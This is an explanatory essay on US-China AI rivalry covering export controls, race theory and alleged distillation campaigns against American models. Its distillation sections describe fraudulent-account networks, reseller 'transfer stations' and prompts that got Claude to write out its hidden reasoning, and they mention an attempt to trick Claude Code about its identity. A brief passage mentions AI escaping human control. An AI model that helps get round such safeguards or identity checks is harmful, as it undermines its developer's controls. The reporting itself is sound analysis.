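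The word "only" is the weak point in that claim. A developer can distil a model first and then improve it with reinforcement learning, so the staff and compute saved by imitation can go to original work. The author concedes that resourceful researchers can end up ahead of the model they learned from. A temporary setback also has some value to anyone who thinks a few months matter.

The case for keeping a route open is strongest where a rival could build a substitute quickly and cheaply, because closing the route would then gain little time. Interconnected argues that extreme ultraviolet lithography machines are a much better target for controls than the data industry, which has low barriers to entry, because the machines are far harder to replace. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping the American lead. Such controls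 can even help people who want to sell chips to China, since Chinese buyers will depend on foreign chips for longer if Chinese factories cannot make good replacements.

### Narrow controls and where to set them

Few defenders of chip sales want to sell everything. Huang accepts that national security requires some limits. Lutnick based his limit on the best American product and settled on selling the "fourth best". House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), in an August letter to Lutnick, proposed basing the limit on China's best product instead. Under this proposal, American companies could sell chips that are at most marginally better than the most advanced ones China makes in commercial quantities, and total Chinese computing power could not exceed 10% of the American level.

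How much a chip sale adds to China's computing capability depends on how the chip compares with China's own best. Suppose China's best chip scored 100 for performance. An American chip that scored 110 could take many of Huawei's customers while being only 10% more powerful. One that scored 300 would be three times as powerful, even if three better chips were on sale in the United States. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, made a similar argument when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested selling China older versions of Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced line at the time. In the Washington Examiner's *China hawks urge caution as Bessent floats sales of top Nvidia chips*, he argued that they should be compared with what Huawei could make by the time they were sold.

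The committee needs the 10% cap because many mediocre chips can do the work of fewer good ones. Its rule would also loosen over time, since each improvement at Huawei would allow Nvidia to sell China better chips. This protects Nvidia's market share, but it also means the U.S. would give China more help as China's own chips improved.

Narrow controls can also spread. Mueller argues that controls on computing power cannot work without covering more and more of the digital economy, because buyers find ways around each new barrier. The November rule on rented compute partly fits this pattern. To stop chips being diverted to China, it added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, although Morrison Foerster notes that qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt. Each extension adds to the burden on the United States, so a control that passed the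 break-even test when it was narrow may fail it later.

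## The case against treating AI as a single race, in the West and in China

People who disagree about chip sales and student visas mostly agree that the United States should stay ahead of China in AI. Some critics question what being ahead would mean. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) objects to treating the rivalry as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor", as the Trump administration did in its 2025 plan, *Winning the AI Race*. Some critics expect power to go to the country that uses AI most widely, whoever invents it. Others think China is mostly pursuing other goals. Still others think that calling AI a race makes it more dangerous for everyone.

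### Diffusion theory

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argued in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that scholars and officials pay too much attention to who invents things. He studies general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and combine well with other inventions. They raise productivity a great deal, but only after businesses have rebuilt their work around them, which can take decades. The country that spreads the technology through its whole economy fastest gains the most. Doing so requires many competent engineers more than a few brilliant ones, so Ding examines what he calls "skill infrastructure", the schools and courses that train them.

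Ding tests the theory on three industrial revolutions. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, discusses all three. Britain led the first because it had a large class of mechanical and civil engineers, who carried machinery into one industry after another. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the leading chemists, but the United States pulled ahead by putting machine tools and interchangeable parts into factories of every kind. In the 1980s, Japan dominated consumer electronics, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. But computers spread more widely through American businesses, and the United States had the productivity boom of the 1990s. Japan is the most useful case because the older theory, in which countries rise by dominating the newest industries, wrongly predicted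 a change of leader.

Ding expects the United States to do well at spreading AI and thinks its policymakers are "fixated on preventing cutting-edge innovations from leaking to China". If he is right, a copied model adds little to Chinese power until a great many Chinese businesses have learned to use it. They have been slow to adopt earlier technology. In his ChinAI newsletter issue *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he points out that they use cloud computing at half the American rate, although China has large cloud companies. He calls turning away Chinese students self-destructive because they add to America's supply of AI engineers. Chip controls also look worse over his timescale of ten years or more, which would give China time to build its own chip industry.

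Daniel Drezner, one of the reviewers, finds the history persuasive but the theory hard to use. He says that a technology is difficult to identify as general-purpose before it has spread, and that few politicians plan for results decades away. Ding answers that researchers can make a reasonable guess in advance, for example by counting how many fields of technology appear in the patents that mention an invention. He adds that leaders can at least learn from scholarship what to avoid.

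David Kang's simpler explanation of the Japanese case is that Japan was too small. With fewer people than the United States, Japan could match the American economy only with far higher output per person. China has four times as many people as the United States and could match it with a quarter of the output per person. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, because a large, poor country has to spend much of its output on its own people. He recommends multiplying GDP by GDP per person. In the early 1990s Japan had about 71% of American GDP and 85% of American GDP per person, which gives it roughly 60% of the American score. China has about 65% of American GDP, but spread over four times as many people, so it scores only about 11%. On GDP alone the two challengers are nearly level, so most of Ding's answer to Kang comes from the choice of measure.

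A more serious objection is that AI, unlike electricity, might do much of the work of installing and improving itself. An electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. Two other reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, raise this possibility, and Ding concedes in ChinAI that AI could be different if it speeds up its own development. He replies by citing an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up bad machine-written code, and they had to redesign their jobs around directing and monitoring AI agents. Ding asks how long a whole economy would take to make such changes. The question is fair, but the experiment involved one small team using the models of that time, and better models could do the cleanup.

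The theory is also about whole economies, while some uses of AI need very few users. A team of government hackers can start using a new model without waiting for factories to reorganise. Anthropic claims that armies could field new abilities in weeks. Ding responds with his research on electricity, which changed armed forces over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. That is good evidence about armies as a whole but weaker evidence about hacking tools. Ding concedes that Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might give the government an early look at a Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, but he doubts that such models help attackers more than defenders.

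### China's several contests

Chan told the House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and companies are running several races at once. They want to build models that need less computing power, get people and businesses everywhere to use them, and put AI inside physical machines. They do this partly out of necessity, because Chinese companies have less to spend. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chan said the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything depended on compute.

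Robotics suits China better because its factories already make the batteries, sensors and motors that robots need. The Chinese company Unitree reported making more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots by remote control to collect training data. Chan thinks American companies lead in self-driving cars and in the models that control robots but may struggle to manufacture at China's scale.

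The case against a single race need not reassure Washington. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a cycle in which factories that use AI produce data about real machines, and developers use that data to improve the AI. Export controls on chips do little to interrupt this cycle, since running a good open model in a factory takes much less compute than training a frontier model. Someone who accepts both Ding's theory and Luong's facts could conclude that the United States is protecting the wrong thing and is in more trouble than it realises. Luong leaves open whether Beijing prefers this strategy or adopted it because chips were scarce.

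The most disputed part of Chan's testimony is the claim that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI. The dispute is partly about translation, because the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either human-level AGI or just AI with many uses. Luong takes official documents to mean the second. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, thinks that reading no longer holds. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 calls for exploring paths to *tongyong rengong zhineng* and deals separately with general-purpose large models, which would be odd if the two were the same. But the term does not appear in the plan's executive summary, and Qian concludes that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled".

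Several Chinese companies are seriously pursuing AGI. In May 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke privately to investors for almost four hours, and a transcript leaked in July. An institution that had invested in DeepSeek confirmed that the transcript was genuine, according to *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026), a report for the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. Liang said that DeepSeek works only on the main line towards AGI and treats its consumer and business products as by-products. He expects models to learn continuously, then to develop their own successors, and only after that to move into robots.

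In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, says that Moonshot also names AGI as its goal and that other developers discuss self-improving AI on calls with shareholders. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

Founders have reasons to talk about AGI whether or not they mean it, since such talk attracts money and staff. Their companies' actions are better evidence of their aims. Qian mentions that in February 2026 MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said AI was writing 80% of its new code. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai said its system had found more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. Neither described the work as a step towards self-improving AI, though an American company probably would have.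 Automating coding is useful to any software company, so this doesn't prove an ambition to build AGI, but it does mean that China could come close to AGI without any official decision to try.

Many Chinese scientists also expect a slower route to general intelligence than Silicon Valley does. They think a machine needs a body so that it can learn by acting on the physical world and seeing what happens. One of them, Zheng Nanning, briefed the Politburo in April 2025 at a session Xi Jinping chaired. Liang's plan, which puts self-improvement before robots, is closer to the American one.

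Chan's description therefore fits the Chinese government's priorities better than the ambitions of the country's leading developers, and he partly acknowledged this by naming DeepSeek and Alibaba as exceptions. The government's priorities are changing too. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who also spoke to Thompson, said AI is now "far and away" the technology China's leaders care about most, though they value it mainly for what it does for other industries.

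### Whether race talk makes the race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI as a race could be harmful even if nobody was racing yet. This is the security dilemma again, except that the two sides skip safety tests instead of building extra weapons, and each sees the other's haste as proof that it was right to hurry. Paul Scharre of CNAS focused on military AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He thought it did not meet the usual definition of an arms race, but he feared that countries that believed they were in one would deploy unsafe systems.

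Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, applies the warning to current American policy. He accepts that the competition and its risks are real, but thinks a strategy built on a decisive race to AGI could be far worse than the threat it is meant to address. Qian's account suggests one way this could happen. Many American observers were relieved that Beijing did not share Silicon Valley's beliefs about AGI, yet officials in Washington keep announcing, where Chinese leaders can hear them, that whoever reaches AGI first will dominate the world.

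The usual reply is that if one side holds back, the other takes the lead. Thompson often hears the argument that America ought to slow down but can't unless China does, and China won't. This is a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Sheehan agrees that the dilemma is real, but he doubts that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, and says nuclear specialists find it hard to believe that it could disable another country's deterrent. If they are right, coming second would be less disastrous and each side would have less reason to race.

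Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) that can represent both sides of this argument. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, and its AI avoids disaster with probability *s*. Enmity between teams is a number *e*, also between 0 and 1. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0.

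Suppose both teams know that the leader is ahead in capability by Δ. The follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, which makes overtaking worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower gives up trying to overtake when the second figure is at least as large as the first, so the highest safety level the leader can afford is

*s* = Δ/*e*

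or complete safety if Δ is larger than *e*. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. Doubling the lead to 0.6 cuts the risk to 40%. Halving the enmity does exactly the same.

Anthropic's policy is in effect to increase Δ, the American lead, while critics of race talk want to reduce *e*, the enmity between the rivals. Either change alone lowers the risk in the formula, but a restriction that doubles both the lead and the enmity does not. Ding cites a different result from the same paper, about the number of competitors, to question whether a wide lead would be safer at all. In this simple version of the model, it would be if enmity stayed the same. The model leaves out negotiation and treats all safety work as delay, so its percentages are only illustrations.

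The claim that China won't slow down is the weakest part of the reply. Chinese authorities acknowledge the danger. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes policymakers preparing for some of the same risks that Anthropic's researchers warn about. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that the government's latest AI safety framework mentions a possible "self-accelerating trend". In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further and warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. But jacquesthibs points out that the article does not call for slowing down, and some readers take it as the journal's own view. After meeting Xi that month, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without saying what they would be.

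How much ground the United States would lose to China by pausing also depends on where Chinese progress comes from. Chorzempa says Chinese developers see themselves as fast followers who can build on American work on safety. If they also depend heavily on American models, as the House committee believes, an American pause would slow them too, because they cannot surpass those models by imitation alone. China would narrow the gap during a pause but might not pull ahead. People who think China mostly copies therefore have less reason than others to fear that a pause would give China the lead.

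Controls can get in the way of agreements too. Ding expects tighter chip controls to undermine cooperation on safety, especially if the two governments ever want to check each other's promises with monitoring devices built into chips. He allows that the controls might still be worth it, but asks their supporters to take the harm to cooperation into account. Thorbecke wants companies and researchers in the two countries to have direct channels for sharing safety information, which would not have to wait for a treaty.

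### The Chinese account

China's government describes American controls as an attempt to hold the country down. In March 2023, five months after the first broad controls on AI chips, Xi accused Western countries led by the United States of "all-around containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. Beijing's proposed remedy is self-reliance, which has been a priority in its five-year plans for a decade. The latest plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through the controls, above all in semiconductors. But containment does not fully explain the pursuit of self-reliance, since Beijing itself limited imports of H200 chips.

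Chinese officials promote self-reliance at home while offering to share AI with the rest of the world. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi called for open-source development and "openness, cooperation and sharing". In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at American universities, examined the policy documents behind such speeches. They found that the documents link openness to the spread of Chinese technology and influence over technical standards, and that open models also serve the goal of relying less on foreign suppliers. A model that anyone can download may be a public good and also serve Chinese interests.

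Jin and colleagues also tested whether American pressure had pushed Chinese developers towards open models. They counted how often developers copied language-model projects to modify them. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. That fits the Chinese argument that containment backfires, but it is far from proof. OpenAI launched ChatGPT weeks after the October 2022 chip controls and did not offer it in China, which gave Chinese developers another reason to look for open alternatives. China's government had also been encouraging open innovation since 2015.

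Companies give more practical reasons. Liang told his investors that openness was DeepSeek's original intention and that anyone who tried to keep the profits of AI for themselves would be "abandoned by history". He also said that openness costs him little. DeepSeek sets its prices so that its equipment pays for itself in ten months. Another company could download the model and sell access to it, but Liang thinks it could not run the model as cheaply and so would make no money at that price. He admitted that giving the model away would become a problem if DeepSeek wanted much higher profits.

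He was equally frank about the American lead. In *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), excerpts published by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix, he put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the United States, with the equivalent of about 20,000 high-end Nvidia chips and a twentieth of the computing power. He saw compute as the main gap between the two countries. He was raising money and so had a motive to stress what money can buy, but the founder of a leading Chinese developer was still telling investors in private that the shortage American controls aim to create is real.

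Chinese officials have mostly responded to accusations about distillation by attacking American motives, for example by charging the United States with "AI hegemonism". Scholars have responded at greater length. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (May 2026) argues that distillation is an ordinary technique that was called "theft" only when Chinese companies used it. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained their Alpaca and Vicuna models on data from OpenAI's GPT models without a similar outcry. Anthropic, which made the loudest accusations, had itself agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books in its training data. On this view, American companies want the government to protect their huge investments from cheaper rivals, and the government wants a security argument against a competitor.

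The charge of double standards has some force, but the Fudan article defends distillation in general and hardly addresses how Chinese companies allegedly did it. It repeats Anthropic's allegation that they used fraudulent accounts and does not deny it. Its main example of an American company distilling a Chinese model isn't comparable, because the coding company Cursor built its product on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and had no need to harvest answers through false accounts. Cursor did fail to credit Moonshot at first, but that is a different fault from using fraudulent accounts.

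The article's case for Chinese originality is stronger. It argues that distillation cannot supply a new network design or a cheaper way of running a model, and gives DeepSeek's memory-saving attention methods as examples of both. Chan made a similar point to Congress. But the article goes too far when it places Chinese models level with the best closed American ones, a claim that is hard to reconcile with what Liang had told his investors the same month.

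### The questions that divide the positions

Most of these disagreements are about how much capability reaches China by each route. The House committee thinks China could not compete without what it takes from abroad, Fudan's scholars think this explains little of China's ability to compete, and most of the other writers fall somewhere between. People who agree on the amount can still disagree about whether the United States can restrict a route without losing more than China does, and the answer may well differ for a lithography machine, a doctoral student and a web account. Both questions depend on how much a short lead matters. A few months could matter enormously if AI soon begins improving itself, or if one early model can break into a rival's networks. If Ding is right about diffusion, a few months will hardly matter, and the United States would gain more by teaching its own businesses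 to use the AI it already has.

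## Collecting training data from American models through paid access

Anyone with an account and a way to pay can send questions to a leading American model and keep the answers. American developers allow most uses of those answers but forbid customers from training competing models on them, and some refuse to serve Chinese customers. During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and three U.S. security agencies accused Chinese companies of breaking these rules on a huge scale. Beijing rejects the accusation, and only the accusers hold the logs needed to verify the scale.

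### How a student learns from a teacher's answers

Distillation used to mean something narrower. Google researchers developed "knowledge distillation" in 2015 for image and speech recognition, explains Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Helen Toner leads CSET and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. In the original method the student copies the teacher's whole list of probabilities. Applied to a language model, suppose the teacher gives each possible next token *i* a probability *pᵢ* and the student gives it *qᵢ*. Training makes this sum as small as possible:

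−Σ *pᵢ* log *qᵢ*

The sum is smallest when the two lists match. If the teacher gives "Paris" 90%, "the" 6% and tens of thousands of other tokens tiny shares, the student learns all of those figures from a single example, and so learns which wrong answers are nearly right.

An API returns text, or at most the probabilities of a few likely tokens, rather than the teacher model's full probability distribution. If it returns only the word "Paris", training can only raise the probability that the student model gives to that token. Each example therefore carries much less information, so a developer needs a great many of them.

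A developer first picks the skills its own model lacks, such as fixing software, and writes thousands of prompts that exercise them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking the company's model, Claude, to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. One such request is unremarkable, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

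The developer then collects the answers and, if possible, the reasoning behind them. A student model learns more from a worked solution than from an answer alone, so many American companies hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek got around this by giving Claude a finished answer and asking it to imagine and write out the steps behind it. Those steps may not match the model's original reasoning, but a student model can still learn from them.

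Some of the collected answers will be wrong or repetitive, so the developer filters them, for example by running the code or having another model score each answer, and then fine-tunes the student model on the rest. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small project of this kind in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. The paper is one of more than 300 Chinese documents that Reuters reviewed for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because developers can use the result of one expensive query repeatedly.

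A teacher model can also do more than supply answers to imitate. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes developers using a strong model to clean their training data or to grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Almost any model can check that 1 + 2 = 3, but it takes a very capable one to judge whether a program still works after being rewritten in another language. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as this kind of grader. Grading weakens the argument that distillation can only produce a follower, because the student learns from its own attempts instead of copying the teacher's answers.

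### How barred customers get access

A Chinese company that Anthropic refuses to serve can go to a transfer station, a reseller that passes the company's requests to an American model and sends back the replies. The model's developer sees the reseller's accounts, not the customer. According to Anthropic, one such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it.

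SCSP points out that using a transfer station is not evidence of distillation. Many customers may just want a good chatbot or help with their code.

Ordinary intermediaries also make detection harder. Some companies offer software developers a single interface to many models, which can hide the original customer from the company that made the model. Cloud companies also sell access. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share inputs and outputs with the model's developer. If a campaign is spread over several such services, each company sees only part of the evidence. CNAS adds that cloud companies have less reason than model developers to look for these campaigns, since they profit from offering many models, including open ones from the Chinese companies under suspicion.

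### The companies' accusations

*The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, a Just Security article in favour of sanctions, reports that in 2024 Microsoft security researchers saw people they linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House Select Committee on the CCP accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work. According to Seetharaman and Arámburo, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had developed ways round its access restrictions and used third-party routers to hide where requests came from. OpenAI had raised the matter privately shortly after R1's release, according to Taipei Times (2026).

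Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published the same day, describes one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce that ability in languages other than English. Google says it spotted the campaign as it happened and protected the reasoning. It attributes such attempts to companies and researchers around the world and does not accuse any Chinese developer. Yet in April Mahmood told the House committee that Google had accused Chinese companies, and Toner told senators much the same. Google's evidence shows that unauthorised distillation is common, but it does not show that Chinese developers are especially likely to do it.

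Anthropic gave the most detail. On 23 February it accused three Chinese companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it made a larger accusation against Alibaba.

| Company | Disclosed | Exchanges with Claude | What the company allegedly sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading for reinforcement learning, answers that avoid topics China censors |
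| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | over 28.8 million | Agents, software engineering, long tasks |

Anthropic identified who was behind the February campaigns using internet addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. Other companies that had seen the same behaviour confirmed some of its findings. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched details in Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before the company released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

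The Alibaba figures come from an Anthropic letter described in the Reuters article *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). Anthropic wrote that the campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. The reported exchanges average about 640,000 a day. Anthropic also warned that distillation would help China match the abilities of Mythos Preview.

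Outsiders can check little of this. They have not seen the request logs or the rules Anthropic used to classify exchanges as distillation. Transfer stations make distillation harder to identify, because one account may carry several customers' requests. SCSP cautions that all the counts are allegations that nobody has independently verified. A developer also cannot normally see whether a customer trained a model on the answers. The MiniMax case comes closest to showing this, because Anthropic matched the timing of the requests to the company's published product plans, but that evidence is still circumstantial.

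The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much data was collected, since one exchange may contain a sentence and another a long program. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. It argues that even a third of this, for each of the three companies, exceeds "by orders of magnitude" the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. An equal share would in fact be 8 to 21 times as large. But DeepSeek accounted for under 1% of the exchanges. If its exchanges were of average length, they contained roughly 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning data. MiniMax and Alibaba have the larger totals, although DeepSeek gets most of the attention in Washington.

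### The agencies' advisory and Chinese documents

On 8 September the U.S. government backed the accusations. In a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024. The agencies judged that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of this. They went well beyond the companies' accusations by calling distillation the "critical core" of the six firms' development work.

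They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But a developer could run a large campaign and still make most of its progress through other work, so the inference needs evidence of how much the data improved the models. Toner doubted that distillation was even the main reason Chinese developers keep up.

The list of American models the agencies say DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 also conflicts with the models' release dates. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve models listed came out later. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released during 2025. But they date the activity to between late 2024 and mid-2025, and the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone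 may download, so Moonshot didn't need a false account to use it. These errors or loose descriptions don't refute the accusation, but they are a reason to be cautious about its details.

The agencies also describe uses other than distillation. They say MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and check its own software, and tried to trick the tool into believing it was a MiniMax product. Such coding help would save engineers time without producing any training data.

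The Chinese documents that Reuters reviewed are better evidence in one respect, because the researchers were describing their own work. Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models, then refined and scored it. In February 2026 researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan reported using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, which helped them train a smaller model to organise such work. These papers confirm that Chinese companies distil American models, but they do not cover fraudulent accounts and cannot confirm Anthropic's totals. According to AsiaOne, the government documents encourage distillation without telling companies to distil American models.

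### How Beijing and the companies answered

Chinese officials have denied the charge in public but defended the practice in private. The day after the advisory, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance" and called on Washington to stop making unfounded accusations, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). At talks in Chengdu in July, U.S. Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that some distillation might amount to theft of intellectual property. The regulators replied that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it involved theft, but made no definite commitment, a U.S. official told Reuters.

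The second answer fits the published papers better, but it doesn't address the false accounts. The accused companies have said less. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about the advisory, and Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' questions about its researchers' paper.

### Contracts, trade secrets and American distillation

Breach of contract is the clearest complaint. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid it without permission. For this reason, Toner described the alleged campaigns as contractual violations. In November, Reuters still described distillation itself as legal.

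A trade-secret claim would be more ambitious. Toner suggested that a developer who recreates a competitor's training data through distillation might be acquiring trade secrets "by improper means", which in law includes theft and deception. American law generally lets a company study a competitor's product that it bought honestly, so the American developer would probably have to rely on the customers' false identities. It would also have to persuade a court that answers it sells to the public can contain a secret. Hidden reasoning seems a stronger candidate than ordinary answers because the developer took steps to conceal it. Just Security calls the trade-secret question novel and says the federal anti-hacking law may fit better where customers used fraudulent credentials. It also concedes that prosecutors would struggle to enforce any indictment against people in China.

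American developers distil models all the time. Google distils its larger Gemini models into the cheaper Gemini Flash models, and OpenAI sells customers tools for distilling its models. Academics also distil commercial models for research, which Toner says most people in the field accept as long as the result doesn't compete with the original. The models' owners permit or tolerate all of this, so it doesn't excuse the use of false accounts.

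CNAS, however, limits its definition of "adversarial distillation" to unauthorised extraction that benefits a foreign adversary or companies that adversary controls. An American start-up that opened the same fraudulent accounts to train a rival to Claude would fall outside that definition. The limit may make sense in a paper about national security, but it makes the offence depend on the customer's nationality as well as its conduct.

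### What developers have tried

If Anthropic's figures are right, regional bans haven't kept Chinese developers out. Anthropic has since tightened identity checks on its programmes for universities, security researchers and start-ups, which fraudulent customers exploited most, and built software to recognise suspicious patterns across many accounts. Stricter checks also turn away honest customers. Toner warned that many possible defences would wrongly flag legitimate work, and a developer with strict checks may lose business to less strict competitors.

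Besides hiding a model's reasoning, which is the most valuable material, developers can make its answers less useful for training. Google says it has defences that can make a student model trained on Gemini's outputs perform worse, and the three agencies advise companies to "subtly alter" responses to suspected distillers. An honest user wrongly flagged by the software may receive worse answers without being told. The agencies also report that Chinese companies test the quality of the data they collect to detect such countermeasures.

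American companies could detect more distillation if they pooled their evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share some information about it under a 2015 cybersecurity law. Toner had heard in private conversations that their lawyers advise them to limit this sharing because cooperation among competitors might break antitrust law. She asked the Justice Department to publish guidance clarifying what the law allows, which would take little effort and would also help against other misuse.

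### Washington's response

The White House made its first detailed accusation on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, told federal agencies in a memo that foreign groups based mainly in China were running industrial-scale campaigns. He promised to share intelligence with American AI companies and help them build defences, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. Lawfare called the memo "governmental fist-shaking" and doubted that it would worry Chinese developers. The September advisory gave companies more technical detail, but its three main recommendations were again measures for American companies to take.

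Congress has considered going further. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act the day before Kratsios's memo. The bill would direct the government to identify and punish those responsible. The full House and the Senate would still have to pass it before it could become law.

A Just Security article argues that the president already has enough power to act and proposes using it in stages. The Commerce Department would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, which would bar American companies from exporting to them without a licence. A presidential order would then stop the three companies from training models on American cloud services and sanction the individuals and resellers involved. If that failed, the government would freeze the companies' American assets and ban dealings with them. Each stage would include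 conditions for lifting the penalties. The article acknowledges that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

The first stage may achieve little by itself. Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025, but the three agencies accuse it of distilling billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. The listing restricts what American companies may send it, but a transfer station hides who is sending the queries. Just Security reports that Chinese technology companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks of earlier listings.

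Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) mentions warnings that treating distillation as theft could in effect restrict open-weight models, including those trained without it. An American company that downloads a Chinese model has no reliable way to find out where the model's training data came from. If models trained through unauthorised distillation were banned, the company might avoid all such Chinese models to be safe.

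### The June 2026 export directive

The government briefly took direct control of access to running models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including those living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell its foreign customers from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department then authorised release to selected trusted partners, according to a note from the law firm Mayer Brown that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Anthropic later put models of this class back on general sale.

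The reported reason for the order was hacking, not distillation, although it came two days after Anthropic's letter about Alibaba, according to the dates in eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Anthropic had said that Mythos Preview found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser on its own, and officials reportedly feared what would happen if models with such abilities became generally available. Later that month, Osmonbekov (2026) wrote in *Fortune* that export controls still did not cover unauthorised distillation.

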